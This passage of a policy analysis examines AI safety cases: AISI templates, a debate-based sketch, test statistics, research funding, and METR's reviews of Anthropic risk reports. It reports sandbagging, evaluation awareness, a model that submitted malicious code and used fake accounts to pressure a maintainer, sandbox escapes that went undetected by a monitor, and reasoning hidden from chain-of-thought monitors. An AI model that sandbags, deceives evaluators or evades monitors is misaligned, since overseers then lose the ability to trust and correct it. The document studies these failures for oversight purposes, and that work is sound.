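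Like any inability argument, this one also depends on the testers getting the model's best performance. They may fail if they put too little work into prompts, tools and extra training, or if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. To guard against both, the developer can train the model on examples of success and have outsiders review the records of each test. Even then, a hostile government with a private collection of software flaws might train the model more effectively than the developer did.

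This last step has become harder to defend since 2024. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag, but by May 2025 AISI had reported early signs of related capabilities. In 2026 it found that models' measured capability changed when testers let them use more computing power. By May 2026 two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step cyberattack simulations. Less than two years after the template was published, a developer would struggle to use it for a model that capable.

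The template also treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability instead, which could change how convincing a safety case looks. If a case depends on five independent claims and a reviewer is 90 per cent sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) sure that all five are true.

### A sketch based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is about a hypothetical AI agent that is somewhat better than people at AI research and works inside the company that built it. The agent could do serious harm by sabotaging the company's research with false results, and the company's staff could not reliably check its work themselves.

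The company therefore trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hope that honesty will become the best strategy because each side can expose the other's errors. The developer then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
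3. Further training while the agent is in use keeps its error rate below a fixed limit.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

In the sketch, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the company resets the data centre after each run of about 12 hours. If the limit is one error in 1,000 actions and the agent takes 5,000 actions per run, the company should expect up to about five bad actions before each reset. To be cautious, it should assume that the agent chose those actions to do as much damage as possible together. The fourth claim is true only if the agent would need more than about five bad actions to cause a disaster.

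The most serious gap is in the support for the first claim. A debater might avoid certain winning arguments during training so that they are never reinforced, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The second claim is also hard to support because a dishonest debater may win with an argument whose flaw neither side has enough computing power to find. The researchers expected a new form of debate to solve this. However, it gives useful answers only if small changes in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the result, and the sketch has an empty box where the evidence for this condition should go. People may also have biases that a debater learns to exploit.

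Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can currently make a strong argument this way. The sketch is more useful as a research plan. Making the system honest is too vague a goal for a mathematician to work on, but a mathematician could start trying to prove that a debater has not held back its best arguments.

### Grants to outside researchers

AISI also funds other researchers, although its first grants had little to do with safety cases. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* announced the Systemic Safety grants, meant to make society more resilient to AI risks, in May 2024. The government opened the programme that October with £4 million for the first phase, out of £8.5 million overall, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced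 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting infrastructure and systems such as financial markets and healthcare. This research could limit the damage from a dangerous model, but it would not help a developer show that its model is safe.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security, including how to strengthen safeguards. Applicants have to propose work that would not happen without the grant, which is sensible because a public fund achieves little by paying for research that a company or charity would have supported anyway.

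The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the much larger Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). In Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, says that progress on alignment is "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development".

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and awarded its first 60 grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI chose 101 for a second stage and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Some winners also received computing power.

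Some of the projects are relevant to the gaps in the debate sketch. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method meant to make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. A developer that has to show that training reached a particular result could use such a method. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are working with colleagues on rules and incentives for AI systems, a problem close to designing a debate that rewards honesty. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

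In February the government said a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now says on the project's page that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A shortage of applicants is probably not the reason, since 41 shortlisted proposals did not get a grant in the first round. An interruption matters because researchers are less likely to move into a new field, or hire people for it, if they can't tell whether there will be money next year.

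Other governments have supported AI safety research. The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes helped pay for the Alignment Project, and Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years to create its institute. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe machine learning, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. These sums cover much more than safety cases, so they don't show how much governments have spent on safety cases alone.

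### What did the money buy?

AISI is the clearest user of its safety case research so far, because its teams use sketches to choose what to test. The effect on developers is harder to see. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had included safety cases, or something similar, in their plans before AISI announced its programme, so the programme didn't give them the idea. The two companies have been doing test runs, according to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, but few companies are trying to publish safety cases, mainly because they take a lot of work and the benefit is unclear.

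The UK AI Security Institute invited organisations to try the cyber template on real systems, and offered to work with them, in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. By late October 2026 it had not announced any such trial on its blog. A company may have used the template privately, but then other developers could not learn from the result, and helping them learn was much of the reason for publicly funding the work.

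Developers seem to have made more use of AISI's research on testing. AISI says that companies' safety teams have adopted its principles for evaluating safeguards, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have cited its AgentHarm benchmark, which tests whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks. AISI is reporting on its own success, but the difference is plausible because a company can add a benchmark to the tests it already runs without having to explain why its model is safe enough.

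The EU's AI Office is the regulator with the most obvious use for AISI's templates, because it receives companies' written justifications. Officials could use the cyber template as a list of questions to ask a company, such as why it chose its proxy tasks and how it knows the model wasn't sandbagging. They should be more careful about asking companies to fill in the template, because a ready-made structure makes it easier to produce paperwork without improving safety.

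The Alignment Project made its first grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge. In a year or two, AISI could return to its sketches and report which of the missing pieces of evidence the projects have supplied. That would be more informative than counting the researchers' papers, which would be a poor measure of success.

### When developers help to pay

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also fund it. Governments pay for this research partly to gain knowledge that does not depend on developers, but some of the money comes from developers whose own claims may be tested using that knowledge.

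There are good reasons to accept OpenAI's contribution. At the average grant size, it pays for about 12 projects. Frontier developers also create the risks and profit from the models, so it would be odd for taxpayers to pay the whole bill. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, says the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". OpenAI also said its money would not influence which projects AISI chose, according to a summary in Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

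But a company can influence research without choosing the projects. It can fund alignment research, which may help it release more capable models, but not research on how to show that a model is too dangerous to release. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid embarrassing the company. Researchers may also need the company's permission to study its models, even if the government pays for all the work.

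Some of the project's advisers have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. The advisory board includes a research scientist at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Bengio is also a member, and LawZero received one of the grants. Ties like these are hard to avoid in such a small field, and they don't show that anyone made an unfair decision. But AISI's announcement of the awards describes the review process and doesn't include a rule for when an adviser or reviewer has to step aside. AISI could publish one with little effort.

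Who paid for research matters less when other people can check the result. A mathematical proof about debate is right or wrong whoever funded it. But deciding how well a model can score before it counts as dangerous, or whether the volunteers in a study were enough like real attackers, takes judgement, and developers have a large stake in the answers. A government could accept companies' money for mathematical and technical work and pay for research on thresholds itself. It could also replace donations with a compulsory fee on every frontier developer. This would probably require legislation, but it would prevent a company from withdrawing its money after an unwelcome result.

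## Can anyone yet write a convincing safety case for the most capable models?

Developers can still argue convincingly that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability, which is the kind of argument the cyberattack template supports. But in 2026 the most capable models gained some of these abilities. For those, a developer has to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't misuse the abilities, and the evidence for such claims is much weaker.

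### When a model is too capable for an inability argument

OpenAI's safety framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and relied on safeguards in those areas. The models stayed below High in AI self-improvement, so there OpenAI could still make an inability argument, which holds that a model is not capable enough to cause the harm. A safety case for one model can therefore need different kinds of argument for different risks.

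Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this threshold. OpenAI still released it, with stronger protections. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools, and controls to detect harmful or unauthorised behaviour.

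Where an inability argument still applies, a developer can strengthen it by deliberately overestimating the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It also counts refusals as successes, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. If a model solves 20 tasks out of 100 and refuses 15, it scores 35. If that score is still below the threshold, it is stronger evidence of inability than a score of 20 would be. But a model can then look more capable just because it refuses more often, and Mowshowitz suspects that this explains some of Astra's large gains.

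A few hundred hard tasks may be enough to show that a model can't do something, because a model with the ability would probably succeed at some of them. A developer needs far more tests to show that a safeguard almost never fails.

### How many clean tests would be enough?

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard in *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* per trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent, or about 3/*n* for large *n*.

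| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |

If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 47 million trials to reach 10⁻⁷. Thirty million one-minute tests would take one copy of a model 57 years, or 1,000 copies about three weeks. Running that many tests is feasible if they are short and automated, but not if skilled people must attack the safeguards or an agent must work for several hours in each one.

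These are rates per trial, but the objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch was a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁷ per year. If a model performs a billion tasks a year and fails at one in 10 million, it will fail about 100 times a year. To bring the expected number of failures down to 10⁻⁷ a year, the developer would need a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁶ per task, and 3 × 10¹⁶ trials without a failure to demonstrate it. Few failures would cause a disaster, so the developer could accept a higher failure rate, but it would then need evidence of how rarely a failure leads to disaster.

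Combining safeguards can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in at most one task in 1,000, and a monitor misses at most one attempt in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a harmful action gets through in at most one task in a million. The developer can test each rate with 3,000 clean trials instead of testing the combination with 3 million. But a monitor that is a similar AI model may have the same blind spots. In the worst case, it misses every attempt the model makes, and harmful actions get through in up to one task in 1,000.

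This arithmetic assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which the model will be used. Attackers don't choose their requests at random. If a filter blocks 999 varied requests in testing but would let through one that nobody tested, an attacker who finds that request can repeat it and share it.

### How doubts add up

A developer can't rely on test results without making other claims. Suppose its argument needs three claims: that the tests resembled actual use, that the monitor works as reported, and that nobody will make the model much more capable before the next review. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15 per cent. Unless the developer knows how the claims are related, it can guarantee only 85 per cent confidence in the whole argument. Confidence would be about 86 per cent if the claims were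 independent, and 95 per cent if they could only be false together. With 20 such claims, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

This doubt can matter more than the risk the developer calculated. Suppose the annual chance of disaster is 10⁻⁷ if the argument is sound and one in 1,000 if it isn't. With a 15 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 0.15 × 0.001, or 1.5 in 10,000, which is 1,500 times the objective. Another 10 million clean trials would barely change the result, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

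### Do models behave the same way under test?

The claim that tests resemble real use became harder to defend in 2026. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review of its Mythos Preview model before staff could use it widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic was worried about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in a day. The institute concludes that developers should keep testing before release but rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

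A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of it in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Evaluation awareness gives a reviewer reason to doubt that good behaviour will continue outside the test, though it does not prove that the model changed its behaviour in response. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In November, its system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported more signs of evaluation awareness, according to Mowshowitz's review.

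Models also respond to who seems to be asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported experiments from Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in *User awareness in frontier models*. They gave Claude models the same tasks with 280 different user identities. When the user appeared to be a well-known figure in AI, the model was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do. It also reasoned more often before answering. Confidence fell by 5 points when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic.

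The effects are small on average, and the researchers saw nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tried. A shift of that size would not move a test result across a threshold it was far from. More seriously, a developer may not know the shift is there. Many alignment tests use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on a real identity. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30 per cent of its written reasoning, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3 per cent of the time.

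Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants to sample what models do when they don't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that such samples don't let researchers anticipate new problems. Developers probably need both samples of real use, which show how a model behaves now, and artificial tests, which can show what it might do in situations that haven't yet arisen.

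### What AISI learned from its July incident

AISI (2026) reports that during AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The obvious excuse is that the model mistook the people for part of a simulation.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by recreating the evaluation with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure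 even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

A developer therefore can't dismiss a bad result just because the model thought the test was fake, or take a good result at face value. Newer models behaved better in this scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation. Improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but improvement that depends on awareness of the evaluation might not.

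The incident is also not evidence of how often such attacks would happen in public use. AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour so it can measure what a model is capable of, and it says its test conditions did not reflect how the public accesses these models.

### Can monitors make up for weak tests?

If tests can't show that a model will behave well, a developer can try to catch it when it misbehaves. Monitors, often other AI models, review an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core part of the company's safety cases.

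Monitoring is becoming a weaker basis for a safety case. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports AISI's findings that many of the properties monitors depend on are deteriorating, some faster than expected. A Chinese technology news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. If a model can do such difficult reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads the chain of thought may learn little about it.

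AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six overall. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

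Other evidence on monitoring actions is more encouraging. Forkast reports that, by OpenAI's measure, this monitoring works better on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results don't contradict each other because they come from different models and tests, but a developer can't assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work on the next.

OpenAI expects its models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Its researchers found that better initial training and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Later training can give the model more control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work, but the results are consistent with AISI's.

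Developers can use other signals. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to examine five in *Loss of Oversight*: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought, the activity inside it, the design of its memory, and training for honesty. But a developer that switches a safety case from one signal to another needs new evidence that the replacement works, because the evidence for the old signal doesn't apply to it.

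### Have AI safety cases left safety engineering behind?

Feakins and colleagues, the York researchers who criticised developers for starting safety cases too late, also argue that the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation does not support what AI developers are doing if they adopt the name without the methods. Advocates usually justify writing safety cases by pointing to those industries.

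In safety engineering, the safety argument comes out of a longer process. Engineers first identify hazards (potential sources of harm) and the events through which they could hurt someone. They then assess and control the risk from each hazard, set an acceptable level of risk, and keep monitoring. Feakins and colleagues find that work on AI departs from this approach in several ways. Clymer and colleagues suggested eventually turning safety arguments into hard standards, which would remove the flexibility that makes safety cases useful. A paper by Hilton and colleagues proposes a separate safety case for initial training, although decisions made then affect every later risk. It also implies that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, whereas Feakins and colleagues think a careful organisation matters more as systems become more powerful and opaque.

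They want managers to consider, before developing a new architecture, whether it would improve performance but make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's findings suggest that developers may have to choose between better performance and reasoning they can monitor.

Starting earlier would still leave some of the evidence missing. Nobody can yet calculate how a training method will affect a model's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, the way engineers can calculate the stress on a turbine blade from well-understood physics. Feakins and colleagues also note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with deliberate attacks. Frontier developers have to deal with accidents, attackers and possibly a model that works against its own safeguards, so they can't simply copy the methods used for engines.

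### Does the person deciding understand the argument?

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) argues that readers can no longer safely assume that whoever wrote a good safety case understood the system. People review documents in a hurry, and AI can write a coherent safety case that no human has fully understood. The paper proposes asking companies to demonstrate their understanding separately.

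A decision-maker would need to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company framed the decision that way. The company would write an "Understanding Basis" to show that the argument is consistent, rests on facts, and either agrees with outside sources or explains why it differs. It would also list the argument's simplifications and defend each as true enough for the decision. For example, assuming that test trials are independent may be harmless in one safety case but ruin another.

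The person responsible would then complete a "Personal Understanding Statement", claiming to understand the argument well enough to decide. To support that claim, they would be tested on whether they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The statement would also record what they don't understand and whether those gaps matter. An examiner could ask an executive what would happen to the argument if the monitor missed twice as many attacks as expected.

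Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the risk that an AI agent, writing code for a fictional robotics company's machines, was secretly pursuing its own goals. They also applied it to a much more uncertain argument, from a 2025 book, that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that they could apply the method in both cases, and that doing so led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as describe them. But they designed the tests for decision-makers without giving them to anyone, so they don't yet know whether the tests measure understanding.

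The robotics example also showed that a business building on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model, to use as part of its own. Frontier developers do not currently make such safety cases available.

The proposal would make it harder for an executive to claim ignorance after an accident, but it would not stop someone who understood the risk from taking it to keep up with a competitor.

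### Will companies in a race write strong safety cases in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, who prefers risk reports to safety cases, doubts that developers will be able to write convincing cases if very powerful AI arrives within about four years. He thinks they are unlikely by then to have good enough security, or good enough protection against models that pursue hidden goals. He also doubts that a company would voluntarily slow down because it lacked a convincing case. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview suggests that a company may allow very little time for checking. Krywko reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down.

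Joshua Clymer is more optimistic about misuse. He thinks companies can already provide high assurance against people using current models to make biological or chemical weapons, because skilled testers have spent thousands of hours attacking some safeguards and found them hard to break. He agrees with Greenblatt about far more powerful systems, and in 2025 he expected that no company could give high assurance about them for at least five years.

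The main reply to the objection is that even a weak safety case exposes gaps. OpenAI, for example, has said that its safety cases depend on the ability to monitor models, so anyone who reads its November findings can see which part of the argument they cast doubt on. A government could then ask what the company will rely on instead, a question that a list of test scores would not have prompted.

This reply holds only if the author admits the gap, despite the confirmation bias Leveson warned about, and someone responds to that admission. A weak case can be useful as a list of unsolved problems, but a government that accepted it as proof of safety could be worse off than if it had received no case.

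### What can a government infer from a safety case today?

| Evidence in the safety case | What a government may infer | What it may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored low at maximum effort, with refusals counted as successes | It probably could not do those tasks with the tools it had | It could not do them with better tools or further training |
| The model passed 3,000 safety tests without a failure | It fails less than about once in 1,000 times in similar conditions | It will fail that rarely in real use, or the yearly chance of a disaster is that low |
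| A monitor caught most attempts to escape | The monitor is useful against that model and that kind of attempt | It will catch the next model |
| The model behaved badly in a test that it described as a simulation | Its alignment has a flaw that the developer needs to explain | It will behave that way equally often in public use |

Officials can generally trust the bad news in a safety case more than the good news, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. They can act immediately if a developer writes that it cannot rule out a certain kind of attack. If the developer writes that the annual chance of a disaster is below one in 10 million, officials should ask which claim behind that estimate it is least sure of, and how large the risk would be if that claim were false.

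## Who checks developers' safety claims now, and what have they found?

A few outside organisations check frontier developers' safety claims, mostly by agreement with the company. The fullest public record comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

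### Three jobs for an outside assessor

An outside assessor can supply a piece of evidence, answer a particular question or review the whole argument.

An assessor can supply evidence by running a test and giving the result to the developer, who decides what it means for the safety case. AISI and CAISI mostly do this when they test models under their agreements with developers. Apollo Research did so when it measured how often GPT-6 Astra showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. METR has done so by attacking the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their AI agents.

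Some questions, such as whether AI is speeding up a company's research, are too broad for one test to settle. The assessor has to choose what evidence to collect, and may need to interview staff and read internal records. METR has investigated such questions at Anthropic and OpenAI.

An assessor can review a developer's whole safety case and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as HSE's assessors did for offshore platforms. The AI Office has the authority to do this but has not published a verdict on any company's justification. METR does it for parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic doesn't call these reports safety cases, but they are among the closest public equivalents because Anthropic uses them to argue for a rating of each risk.

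A developer can truthfully say that an outside body tested its model even if that body never saw the argument for releasing it, so it matters what kind of assessment the body did.

### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see material withheld from the public. METR thought the process was a clear step forward, but warned that the methods used would not work if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

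METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR reviewed both versions. Outside review can therefore lead to changes in a safety argument even when the reviewer cannot reject it.

The next review was more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that neither that model nor its weaker ones were at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the report did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly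 speed up AI research before it could fully automate it.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

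An assessor that can run its own tests is more useful than one that can only review the developer's written safety case. But some of the evidence that reassured METR appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. A regulator that had to decide before release could not have waited to see whether anyone reported a problem, and it would have had good grounds to refuse approval based on the written case.

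### What Anthropic claimed in August

Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated none of its four main risks above "low". It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently than before, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

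The section on automated research contained the claim that METR later examined most closely. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems. Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also saw the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

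The public statement was probably not false, but readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below 2. A government that received only the published document would have missed this, as would an assessor with no right to publish what it learned from the private one.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies use such thresholds to start preparing before a risk becomes serious, so a late warning leaves less time to prepare, even if the present risk is low.

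### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

In a second document published the same day, 5 November, METR answered a question that Anthropic's argument depended on: how much faster the company was improving its models, and how much of that speedup was due to AI. METR did not assess the argument itself in this document.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

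The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
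| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which is why the range in the second row is wider. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The index consists of tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic is getting better at open-ended work.

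METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that is right, and Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, it would be improving them at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It was much less sure about the 80 per cent, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure.

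The interviews helped METR consider explanations that the benchmark scores could not distinguish. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the main cause of the speed-up. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimates were right, an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

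*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason to give safety cases an early expiry date. An argument that a model's successor will not be much more capable within six months is weaker if the company now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year.

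### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information.

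METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An outside expert might therefore have interpreted it differently, but outside experts cannot see the redacted evidence. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

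Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is stronger here than it would be for most safety evidence, because describing how AI speeds up research may help others speed it up, which could make the risk worse. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

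Neither motive is a reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator that can store it securely. A government could require the company to send officials the unredacted assessment, so that they would not have to choose between trusting METR and ignoring it.

### What an assessor needs

METR's terms varied a good deal between its reviews of the August report and its acceleration assessment.

| METR's work | What METR had | What Anthropic could remove |
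|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Anything, including the whole review, though it removed nothing |
| Review of the automated research section, 5 November | The private report and extensive internal data | Non-public information, with METR free to describe important redactions |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews | The same, and it removed most of the key evidence |

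Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change any conclusions. Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have blocked entirely, but removed a great deal from the assessment for which it gave the deepest access. An assessor with wider access sees more confidential information that the company will want to cut, so wider access does not automatically give the public more evidence. Assessors have to negotiate publication rights separately from access, before the work starts.

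The difference between the public and private wording of the August claim came to light only because METR had both versions. Assessors also need the data behind a summary. METR could not have found the miscounted survey answer from a summary that said only that staff did not think the model could replace them.

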